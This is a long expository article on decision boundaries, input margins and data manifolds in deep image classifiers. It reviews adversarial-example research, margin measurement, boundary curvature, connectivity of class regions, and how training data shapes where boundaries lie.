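# Decision boundaries, data manifolds and margins in deep networks

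## What are a decision boundary, a margin and a data manifold?

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. It divides the space of all possible inputs into regions, one for each label, and the surfaces where the regions meet are its decision boundaries. In a deep neural network (many layers of simple arithmetic, with weights learned from labelled examples), training determines where these boundaries lie. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that for every image they tried, in every network they studied, a change almost too faint to see could move the image across a boundary and turn a right answer into a wrong one. Random noise many times stronger often left the answer unchanged. They used the term adversarial examples for these images, which are deliberately changed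 slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong.

Much of the research on these questions uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so the network receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each picture is therefore a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and 3,072 is called the ambient dimension of the data.

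### Scores, boundaries and margins

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the class score or logit. Write fᵢ(x) for the score of class i on input x. The label is the class with the highest score. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs on which the two scores tie:

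Bᵢⱼ = { x : fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x) }

A tie between two class scores is part of the decision boundary only where those scores are also the two highest. If an image scores 2 for cat, 2 for dog and 5 for ship, then cat and dog tie, but the classifier outputs "ship" on both sides of the tie. A tie is one equation in 3,072 unknowns, which normally removes one dimension and leaves a surface of 3,071 dimensions. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) treats a network's boundary as a finite union of surfaces with one dimension fewer than the input space.

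The input margin is the distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary. Put as a search, for an input x with label i:

margin(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which fᵢ(x + δ) = fⱼ(x + δ) for some other class j

Here δ is the perturbation, a list of 3,072 changes, and ‖δ‖ is its length. Even a tiny step past the tie changes the label, so the margin is also the length of the smallest perturbation that does this.

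The word "margin" has at least two other uses. The more common one, as Mouton (2024) points out in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, is the lead in class scores, fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x). A lead is easy to compute, but it is not a distance, because doubling every weight and offset in the last layer doubles every lead without moving the boundaries. Theorists often correct for this by dividing the smallest lead of the correct class over the whole training set by a power of the size of the weights. The result, called the normalised margin, is still not a distance in input space.

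The other use is the distance from a hidden layer's output for an input to the nearest point where the label would change. This has a similar weakness. Mouton, repeating an observation by Jiang and colleagues, notes that multiplying one layer's weights by a large constant and dividing by the same constant at the next layer can make the hidden distance as large as one likes without changing any label. Neither change affects the input margin, which depends only on where the label regions lie.

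The input margin depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the length of δ. Two norms are standard. The ℓ₂ norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm (l-infinity) is the size of the largest change to any single value. The same change can have very different lengths in the two norms. Changing one value by 0.5 and leaving the other 3,071 alone gives a length of 0.5 in both. Changing every value by 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale, gives an ℓ∞ length of 0.031 but an ℓ₂ length of 1.74.

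The usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses it in a public ranking of robust image classifiers, along with an ℓ₂ budget of 0.5. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, its ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. Researchers settled on such thresholds hoping that no perturbation within them would change what the picture shows.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. An image counts if the network labels it correctly and its margin is larger than the budget. Croce and colleagues note that computing this share exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Researchers therefore search for a perturbation within the budget that changes the network's label for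 each image, and count the correctly classified images for which the search fails. A successful search proves that the boundary is near, but a better search might succeed where this one failed, so the published figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

On the RobustBench leaderboard, a network trained in the standard way classifies 94.78 per cent of unperturbed CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 0.0 per cent. So, to the precision reported, every image has a boundary within eight brightness steps. The best entry, which relies on adversarial training (training on inputs perturbed to raise the current model's loss), has a robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent.

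### A linear example

A decision boundary can be very close to an input in one direction even though random noise hardly ever pushes the input across it. This happens even in a classifier simple enough to work out by hand.

Suppose a classifier separates two classes using the difference between their scores, F(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of 3,072 weights, b is a constant, and w·x is the sum of the pixel values, each multiplied by its weight. If every weight is 1/√3072, or about 0.018, then w has length 1 and the classifier compares the image's total brightness with a threshold. Its boundary is the flat surface F(x) = 0, and because w has length 1, |F(x)| is the ℓ₂ distance from x to that surface. An image with F(x) = 1 is therefore at distance 1 from the boundary.

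The shortest way to the boundary is straight against w, which means lowering every value by 0.018. Each change lowers the score by 0.018 × 0.018, and all 3,072 together lower it by exactly 1. The move has an ℓ₂ length of 1 and an ℓ∞ length of 0.018, or about 4.6/255, which is well inside the usual ℓ∞ limit. A viewer would not notice an image darkened by that much.

A random unit vector in 3,072 dimensions is almost at right angles to w. Its component along w is typically about 1/√3072, or 0.018, and half the time it points away from the boundary. When it points toward the boundary, a step of length t moves the score by only about 0.018t, so getting there takes a length of about 55, though many random directions need more. A random perturbation of length 55 changes each value by about 1, the whole range from black to white, which destroys the picture.

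The boundary is 1 away in the worst direction and about 55 away in a typical one, a ratio equal to the square root of the number of dimensions. If each value receives independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the score also shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and the label flips in about 16 per cent of draws. If the noise is reduced to 4.6/255 per value, the same size as the deliberate change, a flip would require a shift of 55 standard deviations, which will not happen.

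Measurements on real data follow the same pattern. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, Szegedy and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier and of a small network with two hidden layers to 0 per cent, using distortions that averaged only about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, yet 51 per cent of them were still classified correctly.

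### The linear explanation, and where it falls short

This arithmetic is the core of the linear explanation of adversarial examples, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They were challenging the common view at the time that deep networks were vulnerable because they were extremely non-linear. If a linear model has n weights of average size m, then changing every input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by εmn. The ℓ∞ length of the change stays at ε however large n becomes, but its effect grows with n, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one. They argued that deep networks have the same weakness because they use components that behave in nearly linear ways, which makes them easier to train.

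This argument suggests an attack that needs little computation, called the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows whether raising each pixel would increase or decrease the loss, and then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases it. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the error of a linear classifier trained to tell 3s and 7s apart rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent. The attack also fooled a maxout network, a type of deep network common at the time, on 89.4 per cent of the altered images. A single linear step works so often on a deep network that it is decent evidence the network behaves almost linearly.

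The explanation also accounts for transfer, in which an adversarial example built for one network fools another. If different networks all resemble the linear classifier that would be learned from the same data, they should be vulnerable in the same directions and even make the same mistakes. When the maxout network and a plain linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial image, they chose the same wrong label 84.6 per cent of the time. The maxout network's agreement with an RBF network, whose units respond only close to particular points, was 54.3 per cent.

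Taken literally, though, the premise is false. Many modern networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide input space into a huge number of cells and are exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents an algorithm that finds every cell along a line between two inputs, and applies it to lines from test images to their fast-gradient-sign counterparts in small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. If the linear explanation held as stated, each line would stay within one cell, but the lines crossed many, typically more than random lines of the same length did. The paper also tested a weaker version of the explanation, in which the cells may differ as long as the slope stays roughly constant, and found that using the slope at the original image gave an average error of more than 250 per cent.

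Direct measurements also show that real decision boundaries are not single planes. Paiton and colleagues computed the curvature of CIFAR-10 boundaries near test images and found that, at every boundary point they examined, the surface bends towards the image in some directions and away from it in others.

The counting argument in this explanation still mostly holds. Any smooth function has one direction in which it changes fastest, and in a space of thousands of dimensions it changes only a small fraction as fast along a random direction. This is true whether or not the function stays linear all the way to the boundary. Without that linearity, though, we can't calculate the distance to the boundary from the slope at the image.

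The worked example leaves a second gap, unrelated to curvature, because it simply assumed that the image was at distance 1 from the boundary. If the two classes had been 50 units apart along w, with the boundary halfway between them, no change within 8/255 could have moved an image across, because such a change can shift the score by at most 1.74. High dimension explains the ratio between the worst direction and a typical one, but it does not by itself explain why the worst-case distance is so short. Explaining that requires looking at the data and at what training does with them.

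### The data manifold

If you set an image's 3,072 values at random, you will almost certainly get coloured static, because photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that real inputs lie on or near a smooth set, called the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

When a camera photographs a mug on a turntable under fixed lighting, each photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers, but the angle of the turntable determines all of them. As the mug turns, its picture traces a closed loop in 3,072-dimensional space. The loop's intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally, is 1. If the lamp moves too, the loop widens into a sheet. Ordinary photographs vary in many more ways. The number of ways has to be measured, but the manifold hypothesis is that it is far smaller than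 3,072.

A curve on a sheet of paper can represent the data manifold. Every realistic input is a point on the curve, and the rest of the paper represents inputs that no camera would produce. Moving along the curve is an on-manifold change, and stepping off it at right angles is an off-manifold change. For example, turning the mug by a degree moves its picture along the manifold, while adding faint grain moves it off. On paper there is one direction of each kind. With 3,072 ambient dimensions and an intrinsic dimension of, say, 30, there would be 30 independent directions along the manifold and 3,042 leading away from it.

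Suppose the left half of the curve is cats and the right half is dogs, and a straight decision boundary crosses the curve where they meet. If the curve is nearly straight there, an input one unit along it from the crossing must move one unit along the curve to reach the boundary, whatever the boundary's tilt. But its input margin is the sine of the angle between the boundary and the curve, which is 1 if they cross at right angles and only 0.1 if they cross at about 6 degrees. Both boundaries label every realistic input the same way. They differ only in how close they pass to those inputs off the curve, where there are no data.

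A classifier also labels inputs that lie off the data manifold, often with high confidence. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a network trained on CIFAR-10, the network assigned some class a probability above one half for 93.4 per cent of the samples. They concluded that such models behave reasonably only on "a very thin manifold encompassing the training data".

The hypothesis is still an idealisation. Nobody has a formula for the set of natural photographs, so an experimenter who wants to move along the manifold has to approximate it, often with a second network trained to generate images. The result depends on how accurate that approximation is.

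### What counts as realistic

A realistic sample is an input that could plausibly occur in the model's intended use, whether or not it resembles the training set. Claims that networks are robust or fragile on realistic inputs may refer to any of three different things.

The least demanding kind of input is an ordinary test input, which is an unaltered photograph, held out until evaluation, from the same source as the training data. Ordinary test accuracy measures performance on these inputs, and the standard network with zero robust accuracy does very well on them.

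An adversary can also alter inputs along the manifold, searching for mistakes using only changes that keep the image believable, such as a slight rotation, a shift in colour, or an adjustment to the internal settings of an image generator. The resulting images look natural, but they are not a representative sample because the adversary selected them for being misclassified.

Natural inputs can change without an adversary, for example because the camera is different, there is fog, or the model is used in another country. The leaderboards of Croce and colleagues include an approximation of this called common corruptions, in which software alters the test images to imitate changes that can occur naturally. The score is the average accuracy over types and severities of corruption. These alterations are plainly visible, and nobody chooses them to defeat a particular network.

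A network could do well on one of these and badly on another. Its average performance on foggy pictures is little guide to its performance on the single worst rotation, and good results on photographs held back from training do not guarantee good results with a new camera.

The standard adversarial example, which changes each pixel by up to 8/255 in whatever way most harms the model's prediction, does not obviously belong to any of the three. A person still sees the same cat, but a camera would be very unlikely to produce that exact pattern of specks. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple detection algorithms identify images altered at this strength almost perfectly, and that detection seems to get easier at higher resolutions. Keeping the norm of the change small keeps the image close to a realistic one, but does not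 guarantee that the altered image is itself realistic.

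## How close is the boundary to real inputs, and what shape does it have there?

Computing the exact input margin of a large network is infeasible, as is computing its exact robust accuracy, so researchers bound the margin instead. The length of a successful attack's perturbation is an upper bound. A proof that no perturbation shorter than some length changes the label makes that length a lower bound.

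### How researchers measure margins

Many of the published distances come from DeepFool, an attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard introduced in 2016. It builds on the linear case, where the distance from x to the boundary between its own class i and another class j is the lead in score divided by the steepness of that lead:

|fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)| / ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇fⱼ(x)‖

Here ∇f is the gradient of a score with respect to the pixel values. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point, computes this distance for every other class, and moves to the nearest estimated boundary. It then recomputes the gradients and repeats until the label changes. If the network were linear, a single step would give the exact margin.

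Projected gradient descent instead sets a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. It takes many small steps that raise the loss, and if a step exceeds the limit, it projects the perturbation back within it. If the attack succeeds, the margin is no larger than the limit, and succeeding again with a smaller limit tightens the bound.

Formal verification gives lower bounds on the margin. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A verifier can write each unit as a yes-or-no choice between two linear rules and the whole network as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem that combines such choices with continuous quantities. If the solver finishes, it returns the exact margin. If it stops early, it can still return a distance within which the label cannot change. But each extra unit can double the number of combinations, so exact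 answers are only practical for small networks.

In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2024) test images with random Gaussian noise instead of worst-case perturbations. They define an image's persistence as the largest noise level up to which at least 70 per cent of the noisy copies keep the label. For a flat boundary, persistence is 1.9 times the margin, so any other ratio gives some information about the boundary's shape. On MNIST and ImageNet, they found that adversarial examples had much lower persistence than natural images. Persistence takes little compute to estimate, but a thin sliver of another class close to the image hardly affects it, even though an adversary could exploit that sliver.

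### Searching in a random subspace

In the linear example, the boundary was about 55 times farther away in a typical random direction than in the worst one. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied the cases in between by looking for the shortest perturbation that changes the label within a random subspace, which consists of all linear combinations of S randomly chosen directions in the D-dimensional input space.

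Suppose the boundary is flat and at distance r, and let n be the unit vector pointing straight at it. A perturbation v reaches the boundary when v·n = r. If v has to stay in the subspace, only p, the projection of n onto the subspace, contributes to v·n. The shortest v that reaches the boundary therefore points along p and has length r/‖p‖.

To find ‖p‖, pick D axes at right angles to one another so that the first S of them span the subspace. The squares of n's components along the D axes add up to 1. Because the subspace is random, no axis is special, and each square is 1/D on average. The first S squares then add up to about S/D, so ‖p‖ is about √(S/D) and

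distance within the subspace ≈ r √(D/S)

When S = D, this distance equals the ordinary margin, and when S = 1 it is 55 times the margin, as before. Because the distance grows only with the square root of D/S, an adversary confined to a random 1 per cent of the dimensions can still find a perturbation only ten times as long as the margin. If the margin is a small fraction of the smallest change a person can see, a perturbation ten times as long may be invisible too.

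The paper extends this to boundaries that curve only slightly. It measures curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side, at its worst point, without crossing it. When S is 1 per cent of D, the guarantee requires that ball's radius to be at least 500 times the margin. For a single random direction in CIFAR-10, the radius must be more than 15,000 times the margin.

These conditions are demanding, but the formula predicts real networks well. Fawzi and colleagues tested four networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 images each and a new random subspace for every image. With S at 1 per cent of D, the average ratio of measured to predicted distance was between 1.04 and 1.10. They also searched a subspace built from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in random sizes and positions, and found an invisible pattern of overlaid text that changed an image's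 label.

Both distances in these ratios come from attacks, so an attack that overshot by the same factor everywhere would leave the ratios unchanged. The paper also doesn't compute the curvature that its theorem requires. It plots two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries look nearly flat except where those of different classes meet.

### How many directions lead to a nearby boundary?

Paiton and colleagues asked how many directions at right angles to one another lead to a nearby boundary, whereas a random subspace samples directions without regard to where the boundary is. They compared two ResNet-50s and two larger WideResNets, and one of each pair was adversarially trained with perturbations of ℓ₂ length 0.5. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, that all four networks classified correctly.

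For each image, an optimiser searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then repeatedly for the shortest one at right angles to all those already found, up to a total of 50. A second step used bisection to locate the boundary along 100 random directions within the subspace spanned by these perturbations. This tests whether the boundary is also close in directions between the 50, or only along them.

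An appendix gives the networks' accuracy at several perturbation lengths for each of the first ten directions. Dividing these accuracies by the accuracy on unaltered images converts them to counts out of the 100 images. The table shows how many images had a boundary within each ℓ₂ distance along the first and tenth directions.

| ℓ₂ distance | Standard training, 1st direction | Standard training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
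|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

After standard training, nearly half the images had a boundary within an ℓ₂ distance of 0.1. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, alters each value by less than half of one brightness step. The boundary was not much farther away along the tenth direction, where 89 of the 100 images had one within 0.25. By the square-root rule, reaching a boundary at distance 0.1 would take a move of more than 5 along a typical random direction.

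The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly up to the fiftieth direction, mostly over the first few. For the standard network, the perturbations were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction, while for the adversarially trained one they became visible at about the twentieth. The boundary usually stayed close between the axes too, although for some images it was much farther away there. These results suggest that adversarial examples occupy large continuous regions, rather than the isolated pockets that Szegedy and colleagues had thought they might sit in.

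The study has several limits:

- Fifty directions are under 2 per cent of the 3,072 available, and the search says nothing about the rest.
- Every distance is an upper bound. The search is also greedy, so a different first choice might have led to a closer set of fifty.
- The authors dropped any sampled direction that left the permitted pixel range before it reached the boundary. As many as 60 per cent of the directions went this way for the standard network, and up to 40 per cent for the adversarially trained one. Long distances are the most likely to leave the range, so the averages between the axes are probably too low.
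- MNIST behaved differently. For more than 95 per cent of its test images, the optimiser found fewer than 30 directions.

Training seems to bring the boundary this close gradually. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used DeepFool to track average margins during training on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The margins jumped after the first pass through the data and then mostly shrank, even late in training, when the error was already low. They were about the same for training and test images, and smaller for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones.

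Overfitting does not explain the shrinking margins well, because they shrank even while test error was falling. A lack of capacity does not fit well either, because adversarial training kept the margins of the same architectures much larger. Mickisch and colleagues leave the cause open. The trend they report is reliable only if DeepFool overshot by a similar amount throughout training, which they could not check without exact margins.

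### Why one flat boundary is not enough

If the nearest boundary were a single flat surface, the search for a second direction would fail. The first perturbation is perpendicular to the surface, so any direction at right angles to the perturbation runs parallel to the surface.

An imperfect search weakens this argument only a little. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at a true distance r, and let t₁, t₂, … be the distances to it along mutually perpendicular directions. Each ratio r/tₖ is the component of the boundary's unit normal n along direction k, so the squares of these ratios add up to at most 1. If all fifty distances are at most t, then 50r²/t² ≤ 1, so r is at most t/√50, or about t/7. A single flat boundary could therefore produce fifty equally close directions only if the search for the closest one had overshot by a factor of about seven.

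Flat boundaries between ten classes cannot explain the fifty directions that the greedy search found. In a linear classifier, an image's class has at most nine flat boundaries with the others. Ignoring the pixel limits, each new direction in the search points along the part of a perpendicular to one of these boundaries that remains after the earlier directions are removed. Nothing remains after nine directions. The boundary near a typical CIFAR-10 image must therefore bend, or come close to the image in many separate places.

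### Which way does the boundary bend?

Curvature describes how quickly a surface turns. A small step along the boundary tilts the line perpendicular to it, and the shape operator is the matrix that gives this tilt for every direction of movement. Its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures, and a CIFAR-10 boundary has 3,071 of them at each point. The magnitude of each is one divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the surface in its direction. In the convention that Paiton and colleagues follow, the surface bends towards the image in directions of positive curvature and away from it in directions of negative curvature.

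They computed these curvatures for 50 images, with ten boundary points each. Although the boundary bends both ways at every point, its average curvature was usually negative after standard training. The boundary was much more curved within the subspaces of close directions than within random ones, which helps explain why a formula for flat boundaries works so well in random subspaces. Adversarial training brought the curvatures closer to zero.

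The boundary mostly bends away from the image, yet it is close to the image in many directions. This could be because the regions of other classes bulge towards the image from many sides. The boundary would then bend away from the image at the tip of each bulge, and many tips would be nearby. This is an inference from the two measurements, since nobody has mapped the whole boundary.

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already reported the tendency towards negative curvature. They examined two CIFAR-10 networks near 1,000 images and found the boundary almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. Different images shared many of the curved directions. A subspace of 200 such directions, estimated from only 100 training images, captured 60 to 64 per cent of the length of adversarial perturbations, 25 per cent of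 the length of random noise, and about 10 per cent of the length of the difference between two random images. The networks were therefore sensitive along directions in which natural images differ little.

Paiton and colleagues argue that the formulas in this earlier line of work are wrong. They tested them on spheres, where every principal curvature equals one over the radius, and found large errors. These errors have two different sources. The error reported for a formula by Poole and colleagues is exactly what would result if the method got every curvature along the surface right but also returned an extra zero for the direction perpendicular to the surface. One extra zero among 3,072 values hardly matters. The formula in Moosavi-Dezfooli's thesis is badly off as printed, because it uses a gradient that has not been scaled to length 1. The 2017 paper prints the same expression but describes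 it as a projection, which requires a scaled gradient, so the mistake may be in the text and not in the computation. The two groups agree about the sign of the curvature.

The same study looked at which classes lie on the other side of the nearby boundaries. In the ResNet-50, adversarial training increased the variety of neighbouring classes for eight of the ten categories, all except bird and ship. In the WideResNet, it did so for only six, and the effect was weaker. The study interprets the more even spread as a sign that nearness in input space follows similarity of meaning less closely after adversarial training. The perturbations suggested something different, because some ships that the adversarially trained network mistook for cars had acquired shapes like wheels.

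### Boundaries built from flat pieces

These curvature measurements used networks with ELU, a smooth activation function, because curvature depends on second derivatives. ReLU networks have no curvature in this sense except at creases.

Each linear cell of such a network corresponds to one on-off pattern of its ReLU units, because fixing the pattern leaves only linear operations. The boundary is therefore flat inside a cell. Where it crosses into the next cell, at least one unit switches on or off, which changes the network's slope and generally bends the boundary.

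A network with two inputs can have a boundary that is made of straight pieces but bends round the origin. One example is a network whose score difference is ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1. Where both inputs are positive, the boundary is the slanted line x₁ + x₂ = 1. Where x₂ is negative, its ReLU outputs zero and the boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 1. Where x₁ is negative, the boundary is the horizontal line x₂ = 1. The pieces meet at two corners, one on each axis at distance 1 from the origin. The nearest boundary point is 0.71 away, along the diagonal.

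Crossing a border between cells changes the slope of the scores but normally not the label. These borders are therefore different from decision boundaries, although papers often call both "boundaries". Tiwari and Konidaris (2022), in *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning*, study the borders between cells in networks with random weights. They build on a result by Hanin and Rolnick that the density of borders grows in proportion to the number of units, much more slowly than the exponential worst case. Even so, a network with millions of units has extremely small cells, and a long stretch of its decision boundary can consist of many flat pieces that meet at slight angles.

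These corners also mean that the theorem on random subspaces, which assumes a smooth boundary, does not strictly cover ReLU networks. At a sharp corner, no ball, however small, fits against the boundary from the inside, so the curvature the theorem uses is infinite. The theorem's formula still predicted the distances in networks of this kind.

Flat pieces are useful in practice because software can compute them exactly. SplineCam, which Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues presented in 2023, does this within a two-dimensional slice of input space. The first layer's units switch along straight lines that cut the slice into polygons. Within each polygon, the next layer's units also switch along straight lines, which divide it further. After the last hidden layer, the scores are linear in every polygon, so the points where two classes tie form a line segment that the program can draw without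 sampling. The picture is exact for the chosen plane, but it shows only two dimensions out of thousands, so surfaces that look separate in it may be connected outside the plane.

### Is each class one connected region?

All of this is local, so it doesn't show whether the network gives each class one large region or many separate ones. Fawzi and colleagues tested this in 2017 with CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, by trying to connect pairs of inputs that received the same label. Their algorithm starts with a straight line between the two inputs. If the line leaves the class's region, the algorithm moves the midpoint to the nearest point it can find with the right label, then repeats the process on each half.

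The algorithm found a path between the two inputs in all 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds. In the first kind, both inputs were ordinary validation images. In the second, one was an image from another class, perturbed to receive the target label, and in the third, one was perturbed random noise. A random blend of two validation images from the same region had about an 80 per cent chance of staying in it, but blends of five or more usually fell outside, so the regions are not convex.

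Later tests gave similar results. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) examined every pair of correctly classified ship images in a test set. The straight line between the two images stayed in the ship region for 89 per cent of pairs, and chains of such lines connected all the ships. In *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, Gu and Borovykh (2023) connected all 25 of their CIFAR-10 pairs, 19 by straight lines and six by curved paths.

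Adversarial examples are connected to real images of their new class, but less directly than those images are to each other. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) measured how far the loss along the straight line between two inputs rises above the higher of the losses at its ends. The median rise was 0.47 for 5,000 pairs of real images from the same ImageNet class, and 5.30 when one of the two was an adversarial example. The researchers could still find a low-loss path to the adversarial example, but it needed more turns. They suspect that such paths are a general effect of high dimension, because they also found them in untrained networks.

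The most demanding test so far checks whether the regions have holes. In a region shaped like a ring, any two points are connected, but a loop around the ring cannot shrink to a point without leaving the region. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, joined four images of one class in a loop and tried to fill the loop with a surface that stayed within the class. They tried 1,000 loops in each of six ImageNet networks and filled all 6,000. On CIFAR-100 they filled all 2,000 loops in trained networks, but only 877 of 1,520 in networks with random weights. They had adjusted the scores of the random networks, which otherwise give almost every input the same label. An unfilled loop does not prove there is a hole, since the procedure may have reached its preset limit before finding a surface.

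The strength of this evidence depends on the procedure's resolution. The procedure accepts a small patch of surface once its corners have the right label and lie within half a brightness step per pixel value of one another. For a 32-by-32 image, that is an ℓ₂ distance of about 0.11, roughly the margin of a typical image in the standard CIFAR-10 network above. A region of another class that thin could cross a patch undetected. A successful path also shows only that its two endpoints are connected, and no number of successful paths rules out a separate region that the sampling missed. Many intermediate points on these paths are blends of two photographs, so a connected region in input space need not be connected along the data manifold.

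There is also a proof that decision regions are connected, under conditions that most image networks do not meet. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, a 2018 paper, considers networks whose layers never get wider from input to output. The scores for which class j wins form a connected set. If, for every layer, the inputs that lead to a connected set are themselves connected, then tracing the set back through the network shows that the region of input space assigned to class j is also connected.

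A second 2018 paper, *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, sets out the conditions: full-rank weight matrices and an activation function that is continuous, always increasing, and able to take any real value. ReLU fails the last two because it is flat for negative inputs and never outputs a negative number. Typical image networks also have early layers with many more units than the image has pixel values. The evidence for connected regions in the networks people actually use is therefore experimental.

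### Language models

Language models take in sequences of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so there is no obvious straight-line distance between two prompts. One way around this is to have the model classify points that have coordinates. *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) does this with in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. The prompt lists the coordinates and labels of some points, and the model labels a new point. Repeating this over a grid of new points maps the boundary.

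The study tested six models with between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters, giving each 128 examples of two classes that a straight line can separate. All six produced fragmented boundaries, where small changes in a point's coordinates flipped the label, even when accuracy on test points was high. The boundaries also differed considerably from model to model. These models are small by current standards, so the result may not carry over to newer ones. The boundary also lies in the plane of the listed points and partly reflects how a model reads numbers as text, so it isn't directly comparable to a margin in pixel space.

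For free text, even defining the decision boundary is difficult. Choosing the next token is a classification with one class for every vocabulary entry, so each step has decision boundaries of the usual kind. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) extends the definition to whole responses through the joint probability of their tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses, and each token choice affects the ones that follow. The paper concludes that computing this boundary directly is impractical and proposes an approximation.

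## What in the training data decides where the boundary goes?

The boundary may lie close to an image in the same directions that separate the classes in the training data. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*. They measured margins with DeepFool restricted to chosen sets of directions, then changed the training data and measured again.

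### One informative direction among a hundred

The first experiment used artificial data, because nobody knows exactly which directions in photographs carry information about the class. Each of the 10,000 training points has 100 coordinates. One coordinate is +ε for one class and −ε for the other, with ε = 5, and the other 99 are random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A random rotation then mixes the coordinates so that no single input is enough to identify the class. A network with ten hidden layers of 500 units classified every test point correctly.

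The table gives the median margins for 1,000 points, with those of logistic regression, a linear classifier, for comparison.

| Directions searched | Deep network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| The informative direction | 2.50 | 2.49 |
| All 99 others together | 12.36 | 38.3 |
| A random three-dimensional subspace of those 99 | 102.0 | 193.0 |
| A random three-dimensional subspace of all 100 | 27.90 | 12.08 |

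The paper describes the 2.50 as ε/2, but if the classes sit at +5 and −5 and the boundary runs halfway between them, the distance from each class to the boundary should be 5. The linear classifier gives the same figure, so the deep network's shape can't explain the discrepancy. Most likely the classes were at +2.5 and −2.5, and 5 was the gap between them.

The boundary is clearly much closer in the informative direction than in the others, but the 102.0 exaggerates the contrast. Under the square-root rule for random subspaces, searching three dimensions instead of 99 multiplies the distance to a flat boundary by about 5.7, which alone would raise 12.36 to 71.

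The margins in the noise directions are finite even for a linear classifier, and the paper's supplement works out why. Suppose the weights start at zero and take one step of gradient descent, so that they equal the sum of all N training points, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. Along the informative direction every point adds ε, for a total of Nε. Along a noise direction the contributions are random and mostly cancel, which leaves about σ√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The distance within a subspace is again inversely proportional to the weights' projection onto it, so

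distance within S noise directions ÷ distance along the informative one ≈ ε√N / (σ√S)

With N = 10,000, S = 99 and classes at ±2.5, the ratio is about 25. It grows only as the square root of N.

Logistic regression had a ratio of 15 and the deep network a ratio of 5, so the network was more sensitive to the noise than a linear classifier trained on the same data. The noise in an ordinary point already has a length of about 10, not much less than the 12.36 needed to reach the boundary. So the network, which Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues call approximately invariant to the noise, is invariant only in a relative sense.

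### Swapping and removing frequencies

The choice of directions matters because a random subspace of all 100 directions mixes informative and uninformative ones, which hides the difference between them. For photographs, the study used the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad gradients of light and dark, and high frequencies are fine detail that changes from pixel to pixel.

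On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. On CIFAR-10 they were fairly even across the range. To find out whether this came from the data or from the networks' architecture, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the swapped images. The swap loses no information and leaves the distance between any two images unchanged. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies along with the information that had been at the low ones, although the new pattern was not an exact mirror image. The swap had little visible effect on CIFAR-10, where the margins were already fairly even.

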